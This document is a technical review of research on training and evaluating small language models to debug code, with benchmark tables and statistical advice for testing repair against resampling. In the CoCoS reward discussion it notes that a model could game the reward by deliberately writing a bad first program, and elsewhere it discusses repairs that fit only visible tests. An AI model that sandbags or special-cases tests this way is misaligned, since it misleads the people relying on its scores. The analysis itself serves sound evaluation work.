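Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse with repair than with fresh drafts on two of the three benchmarks. Afterwards, it did better with repair on all three, so its size had not caused its earlier failure to use feedback. But the trained 8-billion model still solved fewer problems than the untrained 70-billion one on every benchmark. On CodeContests, training widened the gap between their repair scores from 17 points to 24. The gap hardly changed on the other two benchmarks, which were not part of the training.

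The larger model also improved more at repair when its training didn't include repair. When reinforcement learning rewarded only first drafts, the 70-billion model's repair score on CodeContests rose from 27.5% to 32.9%, while the 8-billion model's rose from 10.5% to 10.9%. Training the 8-billion model to imitate the 70-billion model's successful attempts (supervised fine-tuning) didn't help either, and its score afterward was 10.0%.

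*RLEF* also checked whether the trained models were using the feedback or had just learned to write more varied programs. Both models repaired far fewer errors when they were given test results from an unrelated problem, so the content of the feedback mattered. They still solved almost as many problems when they had ten tries, so variety also accounts for part of the improvement.

### Teaching one-billion-parameter models to revise

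Researchers had already trained smaller models to repair code. CYCLE, which Ding and colleagues published in 2024, trained models of 350 million to 3 billion parameters. According to *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, these models learned to revise a program using the task description, the earlier program and the results of running it. CYCLE also used a "past generation mask" to discourage them from repeating their errors. LeDex, from the same year, used examples and then reinforcement learning to train CodeLlama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to explain what was wrong with a program and then fix it.

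Both methods give the model information about the failure. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried to teach intrinsic self-correction instead. Their method, CoCoS, gives the model the task, some test cases, its first program and a note that there might be an error, but no test results.

Without special training, small models mostly left their programs unchanged. Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 43.8% of MBPP problems on the first try and 44.6% after revision. When its revised program was still wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 99% for Llama 3.2 1B and 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

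Prompts that pushed Qwen to criticise its work made its results worse. With the Self-Refine method, it fixed 2.8% of the problems and broke 8.4%. Cho and colleagues also had Qwen judge its own programs, and it accepted about 91% of the correct ones and 88% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted programs would have raised accuracy by less than one point, compared with about 21 points when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

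An existing training method, SCoRe, also failed at this size. SCoRe starts by rewarding the model for a better second program and penalizing it if the first differs much from what it would have written without this training. Because Qwen's second program was nearly a copy of its first, the penalty seems to have kept both from changing, and training collapsed. Cho and colleagues tested this explanation by first training Qwen to write second programs that differed from the first. Training then no longer collapsed, which suggests that the obstacle was a copying habit that training could remove.

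#### The accumulated reward

CoCoS removes the penalty and scores the two programs together. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass, the reward is

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1$$

Here γ sets how much credit the first program gets. Cho and colleagues chose 0.5. The table shows the reward for programs that pass either all the tests or none.

| First program | Second program | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
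|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

When γ is 0, a model that is right from the start gets no reward, so it can score higher by deliberately writing a bad first program. When γ is 1, only the second program counts, and the models in this setting didn't learn to correct themselves. Setting γ to 0.5 is a compromise, but it still gives a model more reward for fixing a wrong program than for being right from the start.

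Scoring revisions by the share of tests passed also gives credit for partial progress, such as going from one passing test out of three to two. This matters most for weak models, which might otherwise have almost no successes to learn from. For Qwen on MBPP, partial credit raised accuracy after revision from 51.2% to 54.2%.

#### Better drafts or better corrections?

Cho and colleagues report improvements of 35.8% on MBPP and 27.7% on HumanEval. They don't show the calculation, but both figures match percentage-point differences for Llama 3.2 1B. After revision, the model scored 59.4% on MBPP with CoCoS and 23.6% with the weakest supervised method. On HumanEval, the corresponding scores were 39.6% and 11.9%.

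Most of these differences were already present in the first drafts. On MBPP, CoCoS's first drafts scored 57.2%, compared with 23.2% for the other method, so 34.0 of the 35.8 points existed before any correction. On HumanEval, first drafts account for 20.7 of the 27.7 points. The overall differences are therefore a poor measure of how well the models learned to debug.

The full MBPP results are more informative. The untrained models had three worked examples in the prompt. The last column is the repair rate after training.

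| Model | Untrained, first | Untrained, revised | CoCoS, first | CoCoS, revised | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.8% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 54.2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 57.2% | 59.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 46.4% | 46.0% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 25% |

Llama, the source of the headline figures, mainly improved at writing first drafts. Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder improved at correction. Their first drafts hardly changed, but they went from repairing almost none of their failures to repairing a fifth and a quarter of them, respectively, and they broke less than 5% of their correct programs. That is a large change for models of this size working without test results.

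The self-debugging skill carried over only partly to new tasks. All the reinforcement learning used 374 problems from MBPP. On HumanEval, revision added 3.0 points for Qwen, 5.5 for Llama and 2.4 for DeepSeek-Coder, or between four and nine problems per model. Some corrections are also quite simple. In one example, the model only had to rename a function to match the tests, because the rest of its first program was right.

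It is also somewhat unclear what the two improved models learned. Since the reward favours a late success over an early one, a model could learn to use some of its new skill only on the second program. Cho and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on first drafts alone. If such a model reached 54% or 60% on its first try, the second program would add little.

### Gains that grow with size

CoCoS covers only models of about one billion parameters. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a clean comparison in *ReflexiCoder*, because they applied one training method to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model writes its reasoning, a program, a reflection on possible bugs and a revised program in one response, without running any code. During training, software runs each program on tests and rewards correct final programs, improvements from one version to the next,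 and short routes to the answer. The training set has about 16,800 problems, many from programming competitions.

The training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on every benchmark. The table compares the trained model with the original Qwen3 8B, run with and without the prompt that asks for reflection.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B | Trained, no reflection prompt | Trained, with reflection prompt |
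|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

As with Llama in the CoCoS experiment, most of the improvement came before any explicit revision. On LiveCodeBench, 14.5 of the 16.4 points came without the reflection prompt. The model still reasons at length before it answers, so it may check some of its work then. Training to reflect seems to help beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. A version trained only on whether its program passed scored an average of 5.2 points lower on three of the harder benchmarks.

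Jiang and colleagues found that the gains grew with model size, especially on LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. LeDex's HumanEval scores also rose with size, from 55.8% at 7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 13 billion, but they don't separate drafts from repairs.

During training, the reward that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, received for improving its programs also fell below zero and stayed there, while the rewards of models with at least 4 billion parameters became positive. Jiang and colleagues conclude that only a sufficiently large model can learn to reflect and correct. Yet the smallest model ended up with the highest score for following the required format. It had learned to lay out its output like a reflection, but apparently this didn't help it improve its programs.

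The change of sign is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. The reward subtracts 0.5 when a wrong program stays wrong and adds about 1.03 when a right program stays right. Take a model that never changes its programs and solves a share s of the problems. Its average reward is

$$1.03s - 0.5(1-s)$$

The reward is negative whenever the model solves less than about 33% of the problems. A small model could therefore have a negative reward just because the problems were too hard for it, and a larger one could have a positive reward without correcting anything.

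Hard problems may also explain why the small model learned so little. The training method compares several responses to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If all of them fail, the model learns little about correct code, but it can still earn reward for the format. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did learn some self-correction from CoCoS, which used easier problems. So the model size at which training starts to work probably depends on the training problems.

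Together, these experiments make a fixed size threshold unlikely. With training, some models of 1 to 2 billion parameters learned to correct themselves usefully. An 8-billion-parameter model had mostly done worse with repair than with fresh drafts, but did better with repair after training. Larger models, however, started from a higher level and gained at least about as much from the same training, often more. Training can therefore make a small model a better debugger, but it probably won't catch up with a large model that gets the same training.

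### Does the learned content matter?

A model can also improve after training, or with a new repair prompt, for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about errors. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested for this by giving each method of learned repair its own placebo. İşcan preregistered the test, fixing the comparisons and the required differences before seeing the results.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and earlier attempts at the 40 tasks had repeatedly failed. In each condition, the model wrote four programs per task. A task counted as solved if any of the four passed the visible tests.

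One half of the experiment used a separate program, which İşcan calls a controller, that had learned from earlier failures which kinds of error matter. It described the errors in the prompt, chose a repair strategy and kept learning during the run. For the other half, İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The training set had 1,964 examples from other tasks, each combining a task and a failed program with a description of the errors. The placebo adapter was trained on the same material, but with the error descriptions shuffled between tasks.

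| Condition | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the learning controller | 10 |
| Prompt from the same controller, no further learning | 7 |
| Prompt with errors from a different task | 8 |
| Placebo prompt with the same layout and no error facts | 12 |
| Adapter trained on matching errors | 8 |
| Adapter trained on shuffled errors | 10 |
| No adapter | 8 |

The placebo beat the learned content in both halves. The controller needed to beat its placebo by at least five tasks but lost by two. The adapter needed to beat both its placebo and the unmodified model by four tasks, but it lost to the placebo by two and tied with the unmodified model.

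This result doesn't support the idea that the learned content helped, but it doesn't show that the content was useless either. The controller and its placebo had different outcomes on only six tasks, and a one-sided test would have reached the usual 5% level only if all six had favoured the controller. The two adapters differed on four tasks, too few to reach that level even if all four had favoured the same adapter. İşcan therefore doesn't claim that the methods are equally good.

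The experiment doesn't show that form is what matters, either. The placebo prompt solved five more tasks than the controller that had stopped learning, but İşcan had not planned to test that difference. The shuffled adapter's lead of two tasks over no adapter could easily be chance. Hidden tests might also change the order. İşcan had planned to run them only if the learned content won on the visible tests, which it didn't, so some of the placebo's 12 solutions may be wrong.

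The adapters show that a model can learn its training examples without getting better at repair. Training error fell by more than 99% for both adapters, including the one whose error descriptions belonged to other tasks. Training scored each adapter on how well it predicted the text of the examples, with no extra credit for a working program. That may be why the results resemble those of supervised fine-tuning in *RLEF*, which also failed to help the 8-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning on test results did help.

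Size made a bigger difference in İşcan's records than any of the learned methods. On one set of 40 tasks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% under at least one of three sampling settings, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60%. The comparison is informal, and it doesn't isolate repair because it measures how often the models can write a passing program at all.

### Do newer 8-billion models need special training?

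Arimbur argues that small models don't need fine-tuning to repair code. Earlier work had relied on it, while Llama 3.1 8B improved with just an error message in the prompt. Arimbur contrasts this improvement with the poor results that Chen, Tao and colleagues got from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. But these studies gave the models different information and compared repair with different baselines.

| Study | Untrained model | Feedback | Compared with | Effect of repair (points) |
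|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | Errors from the tests used for scoring | First draft | +9.8 on HumanEval |
| *RLEF* | Llama 3.1 8B | Results of visible tests | Three fresh drafts | −1.4 on HumanEval+ |
| Chen, Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Verdicts from self-written tests | First draft | −2.0 on average |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | First draft | +0.8 on MBPP |

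"Untrained" here means without special training in repair. The first two rows are both about Llama 3.1 8B. Untrained, it can improve on its first draft when it gets errors from correct tests, but on HumanEval+ it did slightly worse than it would have by starting again. After training with *RLEF*, it did two points better than by starting again. The model therefore did not need special training to improve on one draft, but the training helped it make better use of the same number of attempts.

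Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also improved without special training when it got correct tests, so its losses don't show that it needed fine-tuning. The contrast with CYCLE is also weak, because CYCLE's largest model had 3 billion parameters, and a success at 8 billion doesn't show that models less than half that size would have managed without training. LeDex's 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama is a fairer comparison, and better general training is a likely reason that the newer model needs less help than CodeLlama did.

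*RLEF* attributes the strong starting scores of the Llama 3.1 models to a focus on coding during instruction tuning, which may have included practice at fixing programs. An 8-billion-parameter model that needs no extra training in repair may already have had some during its general training, before its release.

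## How to test a smaller model on debugging

Developers rarely disclose how much they trained a released model to repair code, so finding out how well it debugs requires testing it. Suppose a team runs a 7-billion-parameter model on its programmers' laptops. When a Python function written by the model fails a test, the team's software can either send the function back for repair or ask for a new one, and the team wants to know which works better.

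### From the decision to the tasks

What to compare depends on the decision being made. This team needs to test one model with two methods. A team considering paying for a larger model needs to test both models, each with the debugging loop the team would use for it in practice. A researcher asking whether size matters needs to test several sizes from one model family, all trained the same way.

The decision also sets the smallest difference worth finding. If repair uses twice as many tokens as a fresh draft, a gain of two points is probably not worth having, while a gain of ten may be. The team should write down this smallest difference before it sees any results, because it determines how many tasks the test needs.

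The feedback in the test should match what the model will get in use, including its wording. An evaluator who tests with clear explanations of errors but deploys with raw error messages will overestimate the model's performance. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, built a repair loop that turns raw error messages into short explanations. When they passed on the raw messages instead, the success rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell by 9% on HumanEval and 12% on MBPP, where a failed test often produces little more than `AssertionError`. It fell by only 4% on BigCodeBench, whose tests have descriptive names.

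The tasks should be ones that the model sometimes solves, because tasks it always solves leave nothing to repair and tasks it never solves can't show a difference between methods. A pilot run with several drafts per task is enough to identify them. The same benchmark can be much harder for one model than for another of about the same size. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed the visible tests with all eight drafts on 119 of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, while Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B did so on 24.

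The pilot drafts shouldn't count towards the result. Some tasks get into the sample because the model was lucky or unlucky in the pilot, and that luck won't repeat, so the main run needs new first drafts. When the test compares two models, both should get the same tasks, chosen from both pilots.

Each task needs visible tests, which supply the feedback and determine when the loop stops, and hidden tests for scoring. İşcan used up to 300 hidden tests per task. MBPP has only three tests per problem, which is barely enough to split this way, so MBPP+ is a better choice.

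### Three conditions on the same tasks

The main run has three conditions: repair with the chosen feedback, resampling, and a placebo that replaces the test results with general advice. All three should start from the same first drafts, use the same temperature and budget, and stop at the first program that passes the visible tests. Otherwise, extra tries or randomness could be mistaken for debugging skill.

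The results should include the first-try pass rate, the repair rate and the breakage rate, with the counts behind each percentage. A reader can work out the repair gain from these three rates. The results should also include the cost, most usefully as the number of tokens per task solved on the hidden tests, with input and output tokens listed separately because their prices differ. If the model reviews programs without reliable tests, the sample also needs unlabelled correct programs.

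If hardly any repairs succeed, the evaluator should score each step separately, giving the model the answers to the earlier steps. A program can easily check whether the model noticed, located and fixed an error, but explanations usually need a judge, either a person or another model. Arawjo (2026) warns against running statistical tests directly on a model judge's grades in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, because the tests can produce false findings even when those grades closely match human ones. Arawjo recommends having people grade a sample and using their grades to correct the model judge's.

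### What a few dozen failures can show

Arimbur's HumanEval results are a good example of how little a small number of failures can settle. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true repair rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For a measured repair rate p̂ among n failures, and z = 1.96, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

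| Model | Failures repaired | Repair rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 54 | 30% | 19–43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 28 | 61% | 42–76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |

The two Llama intervals overlap slightly, but the models may still differ. Arawjo lists judging overlapping error bars by eye as a common mistake, since it doesn't answer whether one model is better. A direct test shows that if the two Llama models had the same true repair rate, a gap this large would appear only about once in a hundred tries. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 50 percentage points, so the counts favour the larger model, but its lead could be modest or huge. The counts don't show whether Qwen3, with 8 of 20, is better or worse than either Llama model.

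These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which problems were included in the benchmark. They don't cover variation between repeated runs or adjust for each model having its own set of remaining failures.

The number of failures needed to detect a difference between two models, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% level, is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

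An evaluator needs about 350 failures from each model to tell a repair rate of 30% from one of 40%. At the first-try rates in Arimbur's study, getting that many would take about 1,100 tasks like HumanEval's for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,100 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which fails less often. With 54 failures from the smaller model and 28 from the larger, the test would probably detect only differences of about 32 percentage points or more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation before a run and extends it to evaluations that sample several answers per question. Extra answers reduce the noise from sampling but can't replace a larger set of questions.

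### Comparing two methods task by task

The team with the laptops has an easier problem because it can run both methods on the same tasks. It can then use McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where one method succeeds and the other fails. If the methods are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on each of these tasks.

The table shows two invented results for 100 tasks on which the first draft failed. Repair solves 48 and resampling solves 38 in both.

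| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods solve the task | 30 | 36 |
| Only repair solves it | 18 | 12 |
| Only resampling solves it | 8 | 2 |
| Neither solves it | 44 | 50 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven | 7.6% | 1.3% |

For result B, there are 14 disagreements, and the chance that one side gets at least 12 of them is

$$2\sum_{k=12}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{14}\approx 0.013$$

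The ten-point lead is fairly strong evidence in result B and weaker evidence in result A, where the methods disagree more often in both directions. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 15% for both results. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise.

Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed. To detect a ten-point difference, the team would need about 110 failed tasks if the methods disagreed as rarely as in result B, and about 200 if they disagreed as often as in result A. With separate tasks, it would need about 380 for each method.

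A test can still be too small to confirm the effect it finds. Before the main run of *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan calculated a 72% chance of confirming one of its two main effects and an 83% chance of confirming the other, if they were as large as in an earlier run. If they were half as large, the chances were between 16% and 38%. İşcan therefore decided in advance that a weaker result in the same direction would count as failing to confirm the effect, not as refuting it.

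Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If a model attempts each of 15 tasks three times, it produces 45 results, but a task that is too hard on the first attempt is probably too hard on the other two. An evaluator should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the 15 tasks, not the 45 results.

### How many rounds to allow

Adnan and colleagues measured how useful each extra attempt is by dividing the number of problems it solves by the number still unsolved when it begins:

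$$I_i=\frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

They allowed up to five repairs and found that this share fell roughly exponentially for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. GPT-4's gains had almost vanished by the third attempt, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was still improving at the fifth. They suggest that the stronger model fixes what it can early, leaving few problems it could still solve.

If that pattern is general, a limit of two rounds would make smaller models look worse than they are. But GPT-4 finished with only about six of the 164 HumanEval problems unsolved, so its later shares there come from a handful of problems. The study also didn't compare the later repairs with fresh drafts, so Qwen's late gains may just come from having more tries.

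In Arimbur's tests on HumanEval, however, the smaller Llama model made a larger share of its repairs early. The 8-billion-parameter model made 14 of its 16 repairs in the first two rounds, and the 70-billion-parameter model made 13 of its 17. Across all seven models, the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Model size is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds of debugging to run.

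A short pilot is a better guide to how many repairs to allow. The evaluator can allow five repairs and record how many problems each round solves, then draw one fresh draft for every problem still unsolved at each stage. The loop should stop repairing once fresh drafts solve a larger share of the remaining problems than another repair does. The main run should use the same limit for every model, and the report should give the number of problems solved in each round so that readers can work out the result for a lower limit.

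### How the test itself can go wrong

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Formatting errors count as bugs | One kind of error accounts for most failures, or the first repair fixes nearly all of them |
| The model saw the tasks in training | Scores are lower on tasks published after its training data |
| Repairs fit only the visible tests | Repairs that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones more often than fresh drafts do |
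| Tasks are too hard | Every method scores close to zero |
| Tasks are too easy | Few first drafts fail, so the repair rate jumps about between runs |
| Feedback never reaches the model | Repair and resampling prompts are the same |

Formatting can affect the score more than anything else in the test. MBPP's task descriptions don't always give the function name that the tests use. When Adnan and colleagues stopped supplying it, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate fell from 80.7% to 17.3%, because the model chose its own names and correct functions failed. They also found that GPT-3.5 had added example calls to its programs for 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems, despite instructions not to. These calls run during the test and can make it hang. Reading 20 or 30 failures will usually reveal such problems.

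Leakage is harder to detect. *RepoDebug* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on code from before and after April 2024. The share of its fixes that exactly matched the original text fell from 11.3% to 8.3%, which is consistent with the model remembering some of the older code. But the pass rate barely changed, from 4.48% to 4.45%, and the newer code may have differed in other ways. Leakage is a particular concern for SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real issues from 12 Python libraries. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) asks whether models have learned SWE-bench or memorised it, and cites OpenAI's 2026 explanation of why it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the checked version.

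To recognise repairs that merely fit the visible tests, an evaluator needs to compare their hidden-test failure rate with that of resampling, where the model sees no test results. When İşcan's models saw their code and the failed cases, they passed all the visible tests on 35 model-task pairs, but 9 of the 35 (26%) then failed the hidden tests. With resampling, 16 of 42 (38%) failed in the same way. The failures after feedback are therefore not evidence of special-casing, since the visible tests were too weak to catch every wrong program.

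If a model repairs none of 50 programs, the Wilson interval for its repair rate still reaches 7%. The remedy is to use easier tasks or score each step separately. A model that fails only 20 problems leaves few programs to repair, so it needs harder tasks, though not impossible ones. Arimbur found HumanEval problems that none of the seven models solved even after four repairs, and problems like these don't help compare models.

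Errors in the evaluator's own software can be just as misleading. İşcan built one repair method around a detector meant to recognise mistaken assumptions in failed programs. The detector passed its 136 software tests but recognised nothing in 24 real failures, so the method was identical to resampling. Earlier, İşcan's analysis had labelled results by task but not by model, which merged 290 results into 202. Logging the exact prompts would catch the first error, and checking that the totals match the sum of the parts would catch the second.

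### Repositories and programs with several bugs

Most of the evidence on smaller models comes from single functions, while programmers usually work in repositories, collections of files that depend on one another. *RepoDebug* inserted 22 kinds of bugs into files from 63 GitHub projects in eight languages. The model received the faulty file and a list of possible kinds of bugs, and had to identify the kind of bug, find the faulty lines and write a fix. The table shows the share of cases in which the fix was fully correct.

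| Bugs in the file | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One syntax error | 9.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| One reference error | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| One logic error | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Two to four bugs | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores so close to zero that these results can't show how much better one small model is than another. The low scores are partly due to the set-up. The models got no test results or error messages, and the open models other than DeepSeek-R1 ran in a compressed 4-bit form that can reduce accuracy, while Claude ran through its developer's service. File length also mattered, as Claude's fixes were correct in 11.4% of cases for files under 500 tokens and 7.7% for files of 500 to 1,000 tokens.

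These scores are also out of date for large models. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolves 85.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder-480B resolves 57.2%. Leakage may inflate both figures, and these models get much more help because they work as agents that take dozens of steps. Still, language models can clearly fix bugs in repositories, and a smaller model's failure on *RepoDebug* may be due as much to the lack of tools and feedback as to its size.

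Programs with several bugs widen the gap between larger and smaller models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Stop at One Error?*, 2025) tested this on data-analysis programs that averaged 65 lines. The model had to name the line that caused each crash, without running or repairing the program. When a program had several bugs (2.9 on average), the model had to find all of them.

| Model | One bug | Several bugs |
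|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.6% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 41.7% | 18.6% |

The largest Qwen model scores 1.4 times as high as the smallest on programs with one bug and 4.6 times as high on programs with several. All-or-nothing scoring produces much of this increase, as in the earlier four-step example. With two independent bugs, the smallest model's score would fall from 29.3% to 8.6% and the largest model's from 41.6% to 17.3%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score of zero on several bugs is hard to believe, since it does as well as the 405-billion-parameter model on single bugs. The scoring counts an answer in the wrong format as a miss, which may explain the zero.

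Partial scores are more informative for files with several bugs. In *RepoDebug*, Claude found at least one bug in 24.8% of these cases but all of them in only 0.1%. A repair loop could use that partial skill by fixing one bug, rerunning the tests and moving on to the next. Neither benchmark includes such a loop, so both probably understate what a model could do with tests and several rounds.

Results for small coding agents in 2026 vary a lot with the set-up. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 hand TypeScript tasks to a smaller open model and check the result. One study tried two versions of this set-up with Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. In one version, 12 of 15 programs passed hidden checks, and in the other, 14 of 15 did. Another study used different tasks and strict rules for the answer's format. The same kind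 of model passed 0 of 45 in that study, while Nemotron Cascade 2, a model of similar size, passed 12 and Claude alone passed all 45.

The strict rules explain at least some of these failures. Jain ran the hidden checks on 36 programs that the software had rejected only because the model had removed the leading underscore from parameter names, and 19 passed unchanged. The 45 sessions also covered only 15 tasks, which involved writing code in general, not repairing it. The studies do show that a small model can write a working function and still fail as an agent, because an agent must also call tools correctly and keep to an agreed format.

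Function-level tests are a reasonable guide to which of two models in a family debugs better, but they predict poorly how much better it will be on larger programs. A team that works on repositories should build its test from its own past bugs and give the model the files, tools and error messages it will have in actual use.

### Choosing between repair, fresh drafts and a stronger model

If repair solves clearly more of the failed tasks than resampling for the same money, repair is the better choice. If the two are close, resampling is more practical because the software can generate all the fresh drafts at once, whereas each repair has to wait for the previous one to fail. For models below about 2 billion parameters, resampling is the safer default, since showing them their failed code has often made results worse.

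A mixed rule may do better than either method. It would repair programs that pass some of the visible tests and discard those that pass none. Arimbur similarly suggests that weaker models repair a program when the error message points to the fault, as with an undefined name, and write a new draft when the output is wrong. Nobody has shown convincingly that such rules work for small models, so the team should run the mixed rule as a fourth condition.

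Feedback from a stronger model makes sense when the step-by-step scores show that the small model can write the fix once it knows the cause. Code Llama, for example, repaired more programs with GPT-4's explanations than with its own. The stronger model generates much less text by explaining a bug in two sentences than by writing a 300-line file, but it might as well write a ten-line function itself.

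A larger model is the better choice when the small one can't write the fix even with a correct explanation, or when its successes don't cover their cost. Suppose the small model and its loop cost c per task and solve a share s of the tasks, and a larger model that costs C per task takes over the rest. The average cost is c + (1 − s)C, which is lower than sending everything to the larger model only if

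$$c < sC$$

A small model that solves 60% of the tasks saves money if its loop costs less than 60% of the larger model's price, assuming the larger model does no work on the tasks the small one solves. In Jain's studies, Claude had to assign every task and check every answer. At list prices, Claude's own usage cost less per working program when it wrote the code itself than when it delegated.

Retries can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. On BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 60.2% with Adnan and colleagues' loop, above the 49.6% that others had reported for a single draft from the 32-billion-parameter model. But the two figures come from different prompts, and the larger model reached 74.1% with the same loop. The small model with retries is a good choice when the larger one won't fit on the machine. If both fit, a fair comparison should use the loop with both.
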